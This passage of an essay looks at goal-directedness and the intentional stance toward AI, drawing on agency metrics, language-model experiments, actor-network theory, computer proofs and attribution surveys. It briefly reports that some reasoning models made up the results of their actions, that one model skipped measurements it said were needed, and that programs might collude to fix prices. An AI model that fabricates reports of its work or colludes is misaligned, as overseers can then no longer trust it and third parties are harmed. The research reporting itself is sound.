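In this example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, which serves the same purpose as moving the target in the invented field. A mouse that habitually goes right finds the cheese half the time and scores 0. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score applies only to the range of situations for which it was calculated, and suggest that calculating it under interventions might help.

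A system's success is weaker evidence that it is an agent when its goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a windy grid with a cliff, where they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the best possible policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since many more policies would now do well. But when the researchers had a program search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

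### What the result depends on

For the paths in the grid and the field, the conclusion depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. It also depends on their prior probabilities. An observer who started with odds of a million to one against the system in the field being an agent would end up at only about 7 to 1 in favour, even with the four simple habits as the only alternatives.

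Orseau and his co-authors suggest an ideal prior, in which a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write as a computer program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This makes precise Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description. But nobody can compute this prior exactly, and it limits how strongly an agent description can be favored over a device description. A program of fixed length can turn any goal into a rule for action, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most that program's length. They therefore also consider priors that count computing time, which give less weight to a device description that contains a planner.

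The choice of variables can also decide the result. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the model of the mouse on ice, Kenton's procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the observer counts performing exactly the system's own actions as a goal, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards those actions. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

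One remedy is to penalise complicated interpretations. Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), argues that when a physical system really has a pattern, a short program can translate its states into that pattern. As the Santa Fe Institute puts it, the more complex the interpretation required, "the less real the pattern is likely to be." Suppose a system takes 100 random steps, and someone claims it wanted to follow exactly that path. Stating this goal means listing every step, which takes 200 bits at two bits per step. By contrast, naming one of four targets takes two bits, however long the path. Millhouse's criterion would rule out the random walker's supposed goal, though how short an interpretation has to be is still a matter of judgement.

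Choosing the simplest interpretation may also leave more than one candidate. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), there are in general many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and taking the intentional stance towards it is optional. Dennett said much the same about the two accounts of Ella. A calculation can therefore support describing a system as an agent without settling which beliefs and desires it has. But people who disagree have to state their assumptions to do the calculation, so they can find out which assumption they disagree about.

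### Measurements on language models

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

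In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, but the model could measure as often as it liked. In a separate test, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of a block, to see how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that full use of the model's abilities would give 17.4 cm, and that its actual towers average 16.8 cm. The model has then gained 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75.

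In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three other tasks with blocks. Most fell short of a full score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and said it should probably measure each several times, but continued without doing so. Prompting the model to "really go for it" improved its performance but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

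The score concerns only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have also trained their models to keep answers short or finish promptly, and stopping measurements early would serve either goal. A low score could therefore mean weak pursuit of the stated goal or successful pursuit of another. The models tested are also old by now, and the researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the results of their actions.

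In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the environment, much as in the invented field. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Its choices got worse on larger grids and with more walls. But when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no statistically significant change in performance. These changes would probably have revealed a preference for certain directions.

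When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67 percent of runs. A system with no bias towards keys would presumably have done so in about half. Someone who assumed that the model wanted only to reach the goal would predict most of its moves correctly, and would predict more of them by also assuming a tendency to go for keys. The experiment does not show whether that tendency is a second goal or a habit the model learned from text in which keys are usually worth having.

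Arghal and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone can settle such questions, partly because a system might behave well only when doing so served some other goal. They also cite Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or several agents interact. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small programs to read the model's internal states, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some of its wrong moves may therefore have been reasonable given where the map placed the goal, which nobody could have told from the model's path alone.

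## The science-studies view: a computer as a set of relations and as an authority

Bruno Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) begins with a computer that nobody is trying to explain. One morning in October 1985, a visiting computer scientist named John Whittaker switches on his Eclipse MV/8000 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and a picture of the DNA double helix appears on the screen. His boss likes the picture, Whittaker says the machine is a good one, and they get on with their work.

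Latour then goes back five years, to a basement at Data General in Westborough, Massachusetts. There the same model of computer is a makeshift prototype that the company had not planned to build. Debugging is a year behind schedule, and dozens of engineers are trying to make the machine run reliably for more than a few seconds. Nobody knows whether the supplier can deliver the new chips that team leader Tom West has chosen. Another scene is set in Cambridge in 1951, where James Watson and Francis Crick do not yet know whether DNA has two strands or three.

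A friend lets West into a building to look at a VAX, a rival computer made by DEC. West pulls out the circuit boards and decides that the VAX is expensive and too complicated, with too much protocol in the way its parts communicate. He thinks the design reflects DEC's cautious, bureaucratic organisation. West said it did not matter whether this was true, because the theory was useful. Latour argues that a word like "bureaucratic" was part of the technical assessment of a computer while engineers were still competing over how to build one. By 1985, Whittaker could ignore all that and consider only what he put into his machine and what came out.

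Scholars in science studies call this change blackboxing. Latour borrows the cyberneticians' idea of a black box and adds that people have stopped arguing about it. Whittaker had a user's manual and weekly visits from a maintenance man, but neither led anyone to ask again whether Data General should have built the computer that way. A researcher opens such a box by going back to a time or place where people still disagreed and looking for the suppliers, deadlines, rivals, rules and users. The researcher studies circuits only where people were arguing about them.

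### How a box closes

Latour argues that the builders of facts and machines gather allies, meaning anyone or anything that makes their claim or product harder to challenge. The American telephone company Bell wanted a line across the continent, but its existing equipment could not provide one. It recruited physicists from Robert Millikan's laboratory, and one of them, Harold Arnold, turned another inventor's triode into a reliable amplifier. In 1914 Bell had the new amplifiers at six places along 5,500 kilometres of cable. Any smaller company that wanted to compete now needed a physics laboratory too. Latour asks only whether the new combination of people and things was stronger than its rivals. He thinks it is a waste of time to ask whether Bell's advantage was technical or commercial.

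Latour developed this approach, which became known as actor-network theory, with Michel Callon and John Law. It treats agency as an effect of relations among people and things. *Against Networks*, an essay written in 2004, describes it as more a method than a theory and notes that it does not privilege humans over machines, animals or documents, a rule called symmetry. In Callon's best-known study, from 1986, three marine biologists try to restore the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They need the larvae to attach themselves to collectors, the fishermen to leave the young scallops alone and their scientific colleagues to accept the results. In later trials most of the larvae fail to attach, and the fishermen dredge up the protected stock. Callon describes the larvae and the fishermen in the same terms, as allies who drop out.

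Latour does the same with a windmill. The miller has to deal with a wind that changes direction and could tear off the sails, and with villagers who could go on grinding corn at home. A revolving top keeps the mill working whichever way the wind blows. The villagers come to the mill because they cannot grind as well by hand, and Latour adds that if that isn't enough, someone can make home grinding illegal. He writes that it is no harder to interest the wind in making bread than a group of people in making a vaccine. He means that the miller has the same problem with the wind as with the villagers, which is to make something unreliable behave reliably. This need not imply that the wind has opinions about bread.

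In Latour's final definition, a black box exists when "many elements are made to act as one". Early photographers opened their cameras, coated their own plates and did their own developing. The automatic Kodak had more parts, but its owner could not open it without spoiling it, and so treated it as one object. Pressing the button worked only because the Eastman company had salesmen, repairers and machines for making film. Latour concludes that the more automatic a box is, the more people it needs around it. Once a machine succeeds, it is easy to forget these people and talk as if the machine spread by its own force, a mistake he calls the diffusion model. An example is the claim that AI is "sweeping through" hospitals.

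### Intermediaries and mediators

In a later book, *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour distinguishes two roles a thing can play between a cause and its result. An intermediary passes action on unchanged, so knowing the input is enough to predict the output, while a mediator alters what passes through it. A cable that carries a scan from one room to another is an intermediary as long as it works. A radiologist who writes a report on the scan is a mediator, because the report depends on what she notices and thinks worth mentioning.

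In *Neural Network Nebulae* (2020, in Russian), Andrei Kuznetsov argues that most people treat technology as an intermediary even when they disagree about its politics. Some say a machine simply applies the laws of nature. Others say it does whatever its user wants, as a knife can cut salad or people. Critics reply that designers build their own values into machines, but these critics also assume that the machine passes those values on faithfully. All of them focus on something they consider more important than the machine itself. Kuznetsov thinks neural networks confirm Latour's alternative, in which makers are surprised by what they have made.

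Neural networks surprise their makers, as when Haiku turned out to add 36 and 59 by two paths that nobody at Anthropic had planned. But surprise is weak evidence for a theory about technology in general, since bridges and drugs have surprised their makers too, and many machines do exactly what their designers expected. Whether a program counts as an intermediary also depends on whose work one is following. A television commentator who reads out Stockfish's evaluation of a chess position uses the program as an intermediary, while a developer trying to find out why a new version plays worse cannot. The distinction is therefore most useful for asking, at each link in a chain, whether that person or thing changed what passed through it.

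### A hospital system and its attachments

Isak Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, studied how researchers build and install computer vision systems, which extract information from images. One of his cases is a product that its developer called the MRI Assistant, which helps clinicians plan radiation treatment for cancer. The system takes magnetic resonance images of a patient and produces synthetic images, with the organs and tumours outlined, that clinicians can use to calculate the dose. The developers built it around a pretrained neural network and added a second model to draw the outlines.

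Engdahl heard the story from the developer, an academic he calls Tony, who also ran the company. The system passed its technical tests and Tony thought it was ready to sell, but his team then had to redesign it twice.

| Who or what | What difference it made |
|---|---|
| Medical experts | They selected and labelled the images for training |
| Consultants, whom the team hired with public money | They helped the system through the official evaluations |
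| Hospitals bound by privacy rules | They could not send patient data to outside computers, even encrypted, so the company put a powerful server in each hospital |
| Hospitals in Asian markets with restricted internet access | They could not receive updates online, so the company supplied them on external disks |

All these people and rules were mediators in Latour's sense. The hospitals' rules, for example, changed what the product was. None of this is visible in the network's weights. Suppose that two hospitals use the same system and one gets worse outlines because it never installed the latest disk. An engineer might begin by comparing how the network processes the two sets of images, but would find the fault sooner by following the system's connections than by studying its features.

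Callon called people like Tony "engineer-sociologists" because they have to organise consumers, officials and technicians as well as components. Engdahl adds that a developer with a university post, a good reputation and money is much better placed to do this than others, because they can call on doctors, consultants and regulators. He calls this informal standing a "social license". It helps to explain why innovation stays concentrated in a few places even when anyone can download a trained model. However, his evidence for the MRI Assistant comes from its developer's side, and a hospital physicist might have given a different account of who was unprepared for what.

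Opening the box also means finding the people who make the training data. In another part of the study, Engdahl followed a group building a dataset of everyday activities, which nearly a thousand people in several countries filmed with wearable cameras. Workers at two companies in the Global South described the footage in about four million sentences, an estimated 30 years of work. Under the group's guidelines, they described what a person did, such as "slicing an apple", but not what the person intended or felt.

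Engdahl found a good deal of guidance behind footage that the dataset's creators described as unscripted activities "in the wild". The creators had chosen the kinds of activity from an American government survey of daily life. They agreed with each participant which activities to record, set time limits, showed examples of good recordings and asked people to keep tattoos out of view where they could. One participant reported performance anxiety. A model trained on these videos would therefore learn from daily life as the survey classified it, the participants agreed to show it and the annotators described it. Someone who looked only inside the model might find a unit that responds to slicing but would not learn why the data contained so much slicing.

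### Is AI one thing?

Stories like Engdahl's make it harder to say what "the AI" in a hospital is. It could be the first network, the whole product, or the product plus its server and the people who deliver the disks. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) asks how people came to treat AI as a thing when they disagree about almost everything else about it. In passages that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, she describes the term as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. She thinks the label has a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", because the public and policymakers, unsure what it refers to, have to assume that somebody else knows.

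In Latour's terms, the word "AI" has itself become a black box. Arguments about whether AI is dangerous or overrated can help keep the box closed, since both sides assume that the word refers to one thing. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) also treats AI as a political concept and examines how influential technology commentators use it in public.

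Suchman's criticism counts against sentences that begin "AI believes" or "AI decides". It has less force against claims about one model on one task. Even if "AI" is a vague category, the experiment that replaced Texas with California inside Haiku used a particular set of weights and a particular prompt, and anyone with the same access could repeat it. But a result about Haiku does not automatically apply to the system that outlines tumours, which is easy to forget when both are called "AI".

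### A proof that nobody could read

A computer becomes an authority when people stop questioning its results as well as the computer itself. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how this happened in mathematics, where one might least expect it. His main example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour.

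The proof begins by supposing that some maps need five colours, and takes one with as few countries as possible. Mathematicians can restrict themselves to maps in which three borders meet at every corner. If c₃ is the number of countries with three neighbours, c₄ the number with four, and so on, and the surrounding sea counts as a country, then

4c₂ + 3c₃ + 2c₄ + c₅ − c₇ − 2c₈ − … = 12

The left side can be positive only if some country has five neighbours or fewer. Suppose it has three. If we merge it with one of them, the map has one country fewer, so by assumption four colours are enough. When we put the country back, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. The original map therefore did not need five colours, so a smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours. The case of two neighbours is no harder, and the case of four needs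 a slightly longer argument.

The difficult case is a country with five neighbours. Alfred Kempe published an argument for that case in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, avoided the problem by using a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. A computer then showed that it could not contain any of them. The calculation took more than a thousand hours, and no person could have read through it.

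Some mathematicians thought this was not a proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting it meant letting something like an experiment into mathematics. According to a well-known story, when Haken's son gave a lecture on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe a proof that depended on a computer, while those under forty could not believe one that depended on 700 pages of calculation by hand.

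The younger group's view gained support in 1981, when a student named Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 percent of the part done by hand and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up, and produced a shorter one with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In Latour's terms, they had built a rival laboratory, which is usually needed to reopen a black box that many people rely on.

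Mathematicians came to accept the theorem without reading the whole proof. They relied on a short argument they could read, which explained why the theorem would follow if the programs were correct, and on the agreement between programs that different people had written and run on different machines. This broke with tradition less than it may seem, because few mathematicians had ever checked every long proof they used. They trusted authors, referees and colleagues, though Kempe's readers had been wrong to do so.

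MacKenzie also distinguishes two meanings of "proof". Most mathematicians mean an argument that convinces other specialists, while many computer scientists mean a formal proof, a series of steps that each follow a stated rule so exactly that a machine can check them. The difference led to a lawsuit in 1991. The British Ministry of Defence had promoted a microprocessor called Viper as having a mathematically proved design, and a company that had licensed it sued the ministry, alleging that this claim was misleading. The company went out of business before a court could decide what "proved" meant. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a program for checking such proofs. His proof covered the correctness of the calculations as well as the argument around them.

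### Trusting 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, another proof-checking program, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

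Appel and Haken used a computer for a calculation they had planned themselves. A computer wrote the arguments in these manuscripts, and another program checked many of them. To rely on one of the manuscripts, a reader has to trust different people and programs for different things.

| What the reader needs to know | Who or what the reader relies on |
|---|---|
| Every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones | Lean's checking program and the computer running it |
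| The formal statement means what the manuscript says | A mathematician who reads the definitions |
| The result is new and worth having | Specialists in the subject |
| A manuscript without a formal proof is correct | Anyone who has read it carefully |
| The model did the work, and with how much help | OpenAI |

The second row is easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 1 from the natural number 0 gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A theorem about "n − 1" may therefore be formally correct but differ from what a mathematician would expect when n is 0. The checking program would still accept it, because it checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement and has no information about what anyone meant to state.

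A formal proof removes the need for one kind of trust. If the proof passes the check, the theorem holds whether or not the model understood it or OpenAI is honest. Outsiders can rerun the check on their own computers, but they cannot do the same for the last row while the model is unreleased. Readers have mainly OpenAI's word for how many attempts failed, how the company chose what to publish and what its staff contributed. These facts affect what the release shows about the model, but not whether the theorems are true.

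### Winner: what happens after the box closes

Langdon Winner (1993), in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, accused scholars who open black boxes of stopping too soon. They explain how one design prevailed over its rivals but show, in his words, "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". They rarely ask what a new machine does to people's sense of themselves, to communities and to daily life. He also objected that a study which follows the groups involved in a design will miss people who had no say in it.

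The objection applies to Latour's windmill. He tells the story from the miller's side, admires the miller's cleverness, and mentions only in passing that a law might force people to use the mill. He drops the woman with the pestle from the story once she becomes a customer. The story of the MRI Assistant similarly leaves out patients, except as the source of data that hospitals had to protect. It also leaves out whether the Assistant's outlines led to better treatment.

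Followers of Latour can reply that Winner's idea of how power works through machines is too simple. Winner's most famous example was a set of low bridges on Long Island. He said that the planner Robert Moses built them so that buses could not pass under them, which kept Black people who travelled by bus away from the beaches. Kuznetsov cites work disputing the facts, and adds that Winner treats the bridges as if they simply carried out one man's intention. An actor-network study would also examine timetables, other routes, traffic rules and who owned cars, and might find that the bridges had effects Moses did not intend.

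This is a fair criticism of Winner's example, but it doesn't answer his complaint. The method allows researchers to follow a system to the people it harms but doesn't require them to, and developers are easier to interview than everyone their product affects. Suchman shows that scholars can do better when she asks whose interests the vagueness of "AI" serves. That question did not come from the method, because the rule "follow the actors" doesn't specify which actors to follow first.

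### Collins: who repairs whom

The British sociologist Harry Collins objected to symmetry itself. In a 1992 essay, he and Steven Yearley pointed out that a sociologist who treats scallops as actors has to rely on marine biologists to learn what the scallops did. The sociologist then gives authority back to the scientists whose claims sociologists were supposed to examine. Callon and Latour answered that they were only refusing to decide in advance which differences between people and things would matter, and did not credit scallops with intentions.

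Collins's other argument, in *Artificial Experts* (1990), bears more directly on computers. He argued that machines seem to do arithmetic as we do because we repair their mistakes without noticing. For example, an eight-digit calculator that divides 7 by 11 shows 0.6363636. Multiplying that by 11 gives 6.9999996, and the user writes down 7. If the calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, the user says "about 175". Unlike the calculator, people belong to a society, and so they know what a reasonable answer looks like.

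Engdahl saw a group doing this sort of repair. A biologist was using a vision system to follow individual seabirds on a ledge. Whenever the birds crowded together, the system misidentified some of them, and none of its components registered an error. The researchers discussed several technical remedies without success. Then the biologist mentioned that the birds' feet are hot when they return from fishing, and someone realised that an infrared camera could distinguish birds that had just returned from those that had stayed on the ledge.

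Today's chatbots weaken the calculator example, because they can usually give a height to a sensible number of digits. Machines also repair people's mistakes, as when a proof checker such as Lean rejects a step that a mathematician thought obvious. Latour describes a much older case, the early Newcomen steam engine, in which a worker had to open and close a valve at the right moment until somebody connected it to the piston, which did the job more reliably. So the division of repair work between people and machines keeps changing. But in each of these cases somebody first had to decide what counted as a mistake. Lean cannot detect that a proof is of the wrong theorem, and it made no difference to the tracking system which bird was which.

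Under actor-network theory, researchers give people and machines equal attention. This symmetry is a good rule for starting an investigation, because it stops researchers from assuming that only people, or only the technology, made the difference. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses the theory to argue that criminologists should recognise AI agents as entities with agency, rather than treat them merely as tools. But giving people and machines equal attention does not show that a program that colludes with another to fix prices has agency in the same sense as a manager who does so. That claim needs separate evidence, and the difference matters to a court.

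### Where the approaches conflict

Actor-network theory and Dennett's stances often explain different things. The functions of the MRI Assistant's parts and its supposed beliefs cannot explain why its updates travel on disks, and a list of everyone involved with the system does not explain why it drew the edge of a tumour where it did. The stances are also methods of prediction, whereas Latour's studies mostly explain outcomes after the fact. Someone who wanted to predict Tony's second redesign would have had to ask the hospitals about their internet policy.

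The science-studies view conflicts with the design stance over what makes a claim about a machine true. Latour writes that polonium, the element the Curies discovered, "is constituted by these people convinced that these associations are unbreakable". Read literally, this would make Haiku's method of addition depend on how many people Anthropic had persuaded. But suppressing the features for a last digit changed the model's answer, and would have done so even if nobody had believed the explanation. On a milder reading, Latour is describing how a claim becomes accepted, which takes equipment, colleagues and money as well as a correct result. That reading is compatible with the design stance, and it helps explain why researchers know so much more about some models than about others.

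Engdahl's account of a leading computer vision laboratory also qualifies the design stance. The researchers there watched training graphs, puzzled together over strange images and looked for enough understanding to decide on the next experiment, without waiting until they understood their networks' parts. Engdahl regards this as ordinary scientific work rather than a crisis peculiar to AI, since chemists and sociologists have always studied things they could only partly access.

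Actor-network theory conflicts with the intentional stance over where agency is. List attributes agency to the system itself. In actor-network theory, a system has no agency apart from its relations, so the actor in the hospital might be the combination of software, clinician, server and rules. Kenton and colleagues came close to this view when they counted a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, but they had an experimental test for deciding where to draw the boundary. Actor-network theory has no such test, and its advocates would say that the boundary is itself still in dispute.

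## Do people choose which stance they take?

Dennett held that people choose their stance to suit the job, though sometimes they have little choice. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of Go champion Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. Lee could not base his predictions on the program's code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do. But someone who watches a robot sort objects or reads a chatbot's reply can explain the behavior from either stance, and psychologists have measured which one people tend to take.

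### Thirty-four picture stories

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced the InStance test, a questionnaire about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each of the 34 items shows a sequence of three photographs of iCub grasping, pointing, looking at something or moving its head, sometimes with people around. Below the photographs is a slider with a mechanical explanation at one end and a mental one at the other. In one item, the mental explanation is that iCub was trying to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards, and the mechanical one is that it was off balance for a moment. Participants move the slider toward the explanation they find more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

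The 106 Italian speakers who took the test averaged 40.7, a slight lean toward mechanical explanations. The paper doesn't print the standard deviation across people, but its t-test against zero (t = 28.80) implies one:

SD = 40.73 × √106 / 28.80 ≈ 14.6

About two-thirds of the participants had average scores between 26 and 55. Average scores varied more between pictures than between participants, ranging from 10 to 78 across the pictures.

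An average near the middle can come from people giving strong but opposite answers. One picture had a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 42. The standard deviation would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly along the slider, and 50 if half the participants had gone to each end, so most people must have picked one side or the other. Marchesi and colleagues found the same polarisation among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, of whom 62 leaned toward mechanical explanations overall and 27 toward mental ones.

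That is better evidence than the t-test that some people take the intentional stance toward iCub. The t-test compares the mean score with 0, the mechanical end of the scale. Since no score can be lower than 0, anyone who ever moved the slider away from that end raised the mean above 0.

The researchers meant the mechanical sentences to express the design stance, yet they gave malfunction as a typical mechanical cause. For Dennett, the design stance fails when a system malfunctions. A participant who assumes that iCub is working properly will not easily accept that it lost its balance, and may move the slider toward cheating without having any view about what the robot wants.

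### What moves the score

People give more mental explanations when the robot is with someone. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave the items to 353 French speakers, kept the twelve that worked best together, and then tried those on 135 more people. The twelve fell into two groups, which the researchers describe as scenes of iCub interacting with people and scenes of iCub alone. The first row of the table shows the average of the scores that Marchesi and colleagues published for each picture.

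| Participants | Robot with people | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 106 Italian speakers, 34 items | 50 | 35 |
| 353 French speakers, 12 items | 51 | 31 |
| 135 French speakers, 12 items | 49 | 28 |

Spatola and colleagues suggest that an interaction is harder to make sense of than a solitary action, and that mental explanations offer a familiar way to simplify it. But each picture has its own pair of sentences, and what the sentences describe can depend on who is shown. A story about cheating, for example, needs an opponent. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the people in the pictures from the effect of the wording.

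Personality seems to matter a little. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues expected people who enjoy hard thinking to prefer mechanical explanations. These people gave slightly more mental explanations instead, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two kinds of scene. The paper's results section, however, describes this finding as the one predicted.

Training may also matter. Roselli, Navare and Wykowska (2024) found that psychotherapists gave higher scores than roboticists with a similar number of years of education. The final groups were small, with 16 therapists and 15 roboticists. All the therapists were women and 11 of the roboticists were men, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of training from that of sex.

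The effect of spending time with the robot is less clear. In *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* (Abubshait and Wykowska, 2020), people sat opposite iCub and identified letters on two screens while the robot looked at one screen or the other. They answered half of the InStance items before the session and half after it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score rose by about 0.6 after 96 or 176 rounds, but by only 0.1 after 256. The researchers planned to recruit 63 participants, but the pandemic stopped recruitment at 27. With about nine people in each group, and changes that varied by more than a point between people, a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

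The same experiment measured how much faster people identified a letter on the screen that iCub was looking at. That advantage grew with longer sessions, but the gain in InStance scores did not. A person's attention may therefore respond increasingly to a robot's gaze even when their stated view of the robot does not change. By contrast, *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance*, a chapter on human–robot interaction, argues that contact makes people more likely to take the stance when it creates a bond, for example when they believe they share an experience or a goal with the robot.

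Roselli and colleagues summarise two earlier findings that bear on whether people choose. In one experiment, participants took about as long to pick a mental explanation of the robot as a mechanical one. If the mental explanation were a reflex that people had to override, the mechanical one should presumably have taken longer. In the other, researchers recorded participants' resting brain activity before the test. They could tell from the recordings which participants would lean toward the intentional stance and which toward the design stance. People apparently start out leaning toward one stance, and the scene they are shown then influences which one they take.

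These results do not refute Dennett's view that the right stance depends on what a person needs to predict. People taking the InStance test don't need to predict anything, because the photographs already show what happened. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a discussion of research methods, notes that surveys based on pictures or written scenarios record how people think about a behaviour, which may differ from how they would react to it directly. The slider also forces people to trade one explanation against the other, although Spatola and colleagues acknowledge that the two may not be opposites. A programmer who accepts both explanations has to leave the slider in the middle, just like someone who has no idea which is right. A more direct test of Dennett's claim would give the same person different tasks, such as beating iCub at cards and repairing its arm, and record whether the explanations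 changed with the task.

### Does ChatGPT have experiences?

Surveys about language models have mostly measured whether people think the models are conscious, rather than which stance people take toward them. In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 (it clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). They reported in 2024 that a third of participants chose 1 and that the average rating was about 26.

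Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. The average rating was 22, and 43 percent chose 1. The claim that most people see some possibility of consciousness in ChatGPT is based on the other 57 percent, which includes everyone who gave a rating of 2 or more. Half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or less, and those who chose more than 1 averaged only about 37. The fall since 2023 may reflect a different sample rather than a change of mind, and both surveys concern ChatGPT as people knew it at the time.

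The participants in 2024 also rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, received an average rating of 59 out of 100, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. Most people who said that ChatGPT knows and plans evidently did not think it has feelings.

Some features of a chatbot's language make people more likely to see consciousness in it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion in a model's dialogue influenced people more than apparent knowledge did. People disagreed about what the signs meant, so the same sign could raise one person's rating and lower another's. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026), phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional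 tone, or a reference to the model's own past can have this effect.

Familiarity with AI does not reliably make people more sceptical. According to the same review, Americans who knew more about AI systems attributed more consciousness to language models. In the 2024 survey, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika gave higher ratings, but users of chatbots in general did not. Technical knowledge does not guarantee scepticism either. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because of how it discussed emotions and morality. Google and other scientists rejected the claim.

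### Words, predictions and feelings

The InStance test and the consciousness surveys measure different things, and neither measures what Dennett mainly had in mind, which was prediction.

| What a person does | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Describes a machine in mental words | Preferring "it was trying to cheat" to "it was off balance" |
| Predicts a machine from its beliefs and desires | Changing the prediction when the machine's information or goal changes |
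| Believes that a machine has experiences | Rating it as conscious |

People's use of mental words for a machine is poor evidence that they believe it has experiences. A driver who says that her satnav thinks she is on the motorway may use that description to predict that it will tell her to take the next exit, while being certain that it feels nothing. Someone who says that the office printer hates him probably isn't using the description to predict what it will do. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, goals and intentions to systems that they acknowledged had none, especially when the systems used language and responded to users' actions.

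In *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, Datteri (2025) likewise separates prediction from belief. If two people attribute exactly the same mental states to a robot, but only one of them thinks the states exist, they will make the same predictions, other things being equal, as Dennett had already held. They will give different answers to a survey question about whether the robot really has a mind, but this disagreement makes no difference to how either of them deals with it.

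People can also prefer a mental description of a robot without taking the intentional stance. Datteri (2026) argues that research on robots has focused on beliefs and desires and neglected rationality, which Dennett's intentional stance also requires. For example, a participant in the InStance test can move the slider fully toward the mental description without assuming that the robot iCub will act rationally on its desires.

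### Do mental descriptions help people predict?

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives the usual argument that mental descriptions help. To predict what ChatGPT will say, you can think of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with beliefs and goals to match. This often works, but the mental description may not be the reason, because someone who reasoned only from what the developers wanted would often predict the same answer.

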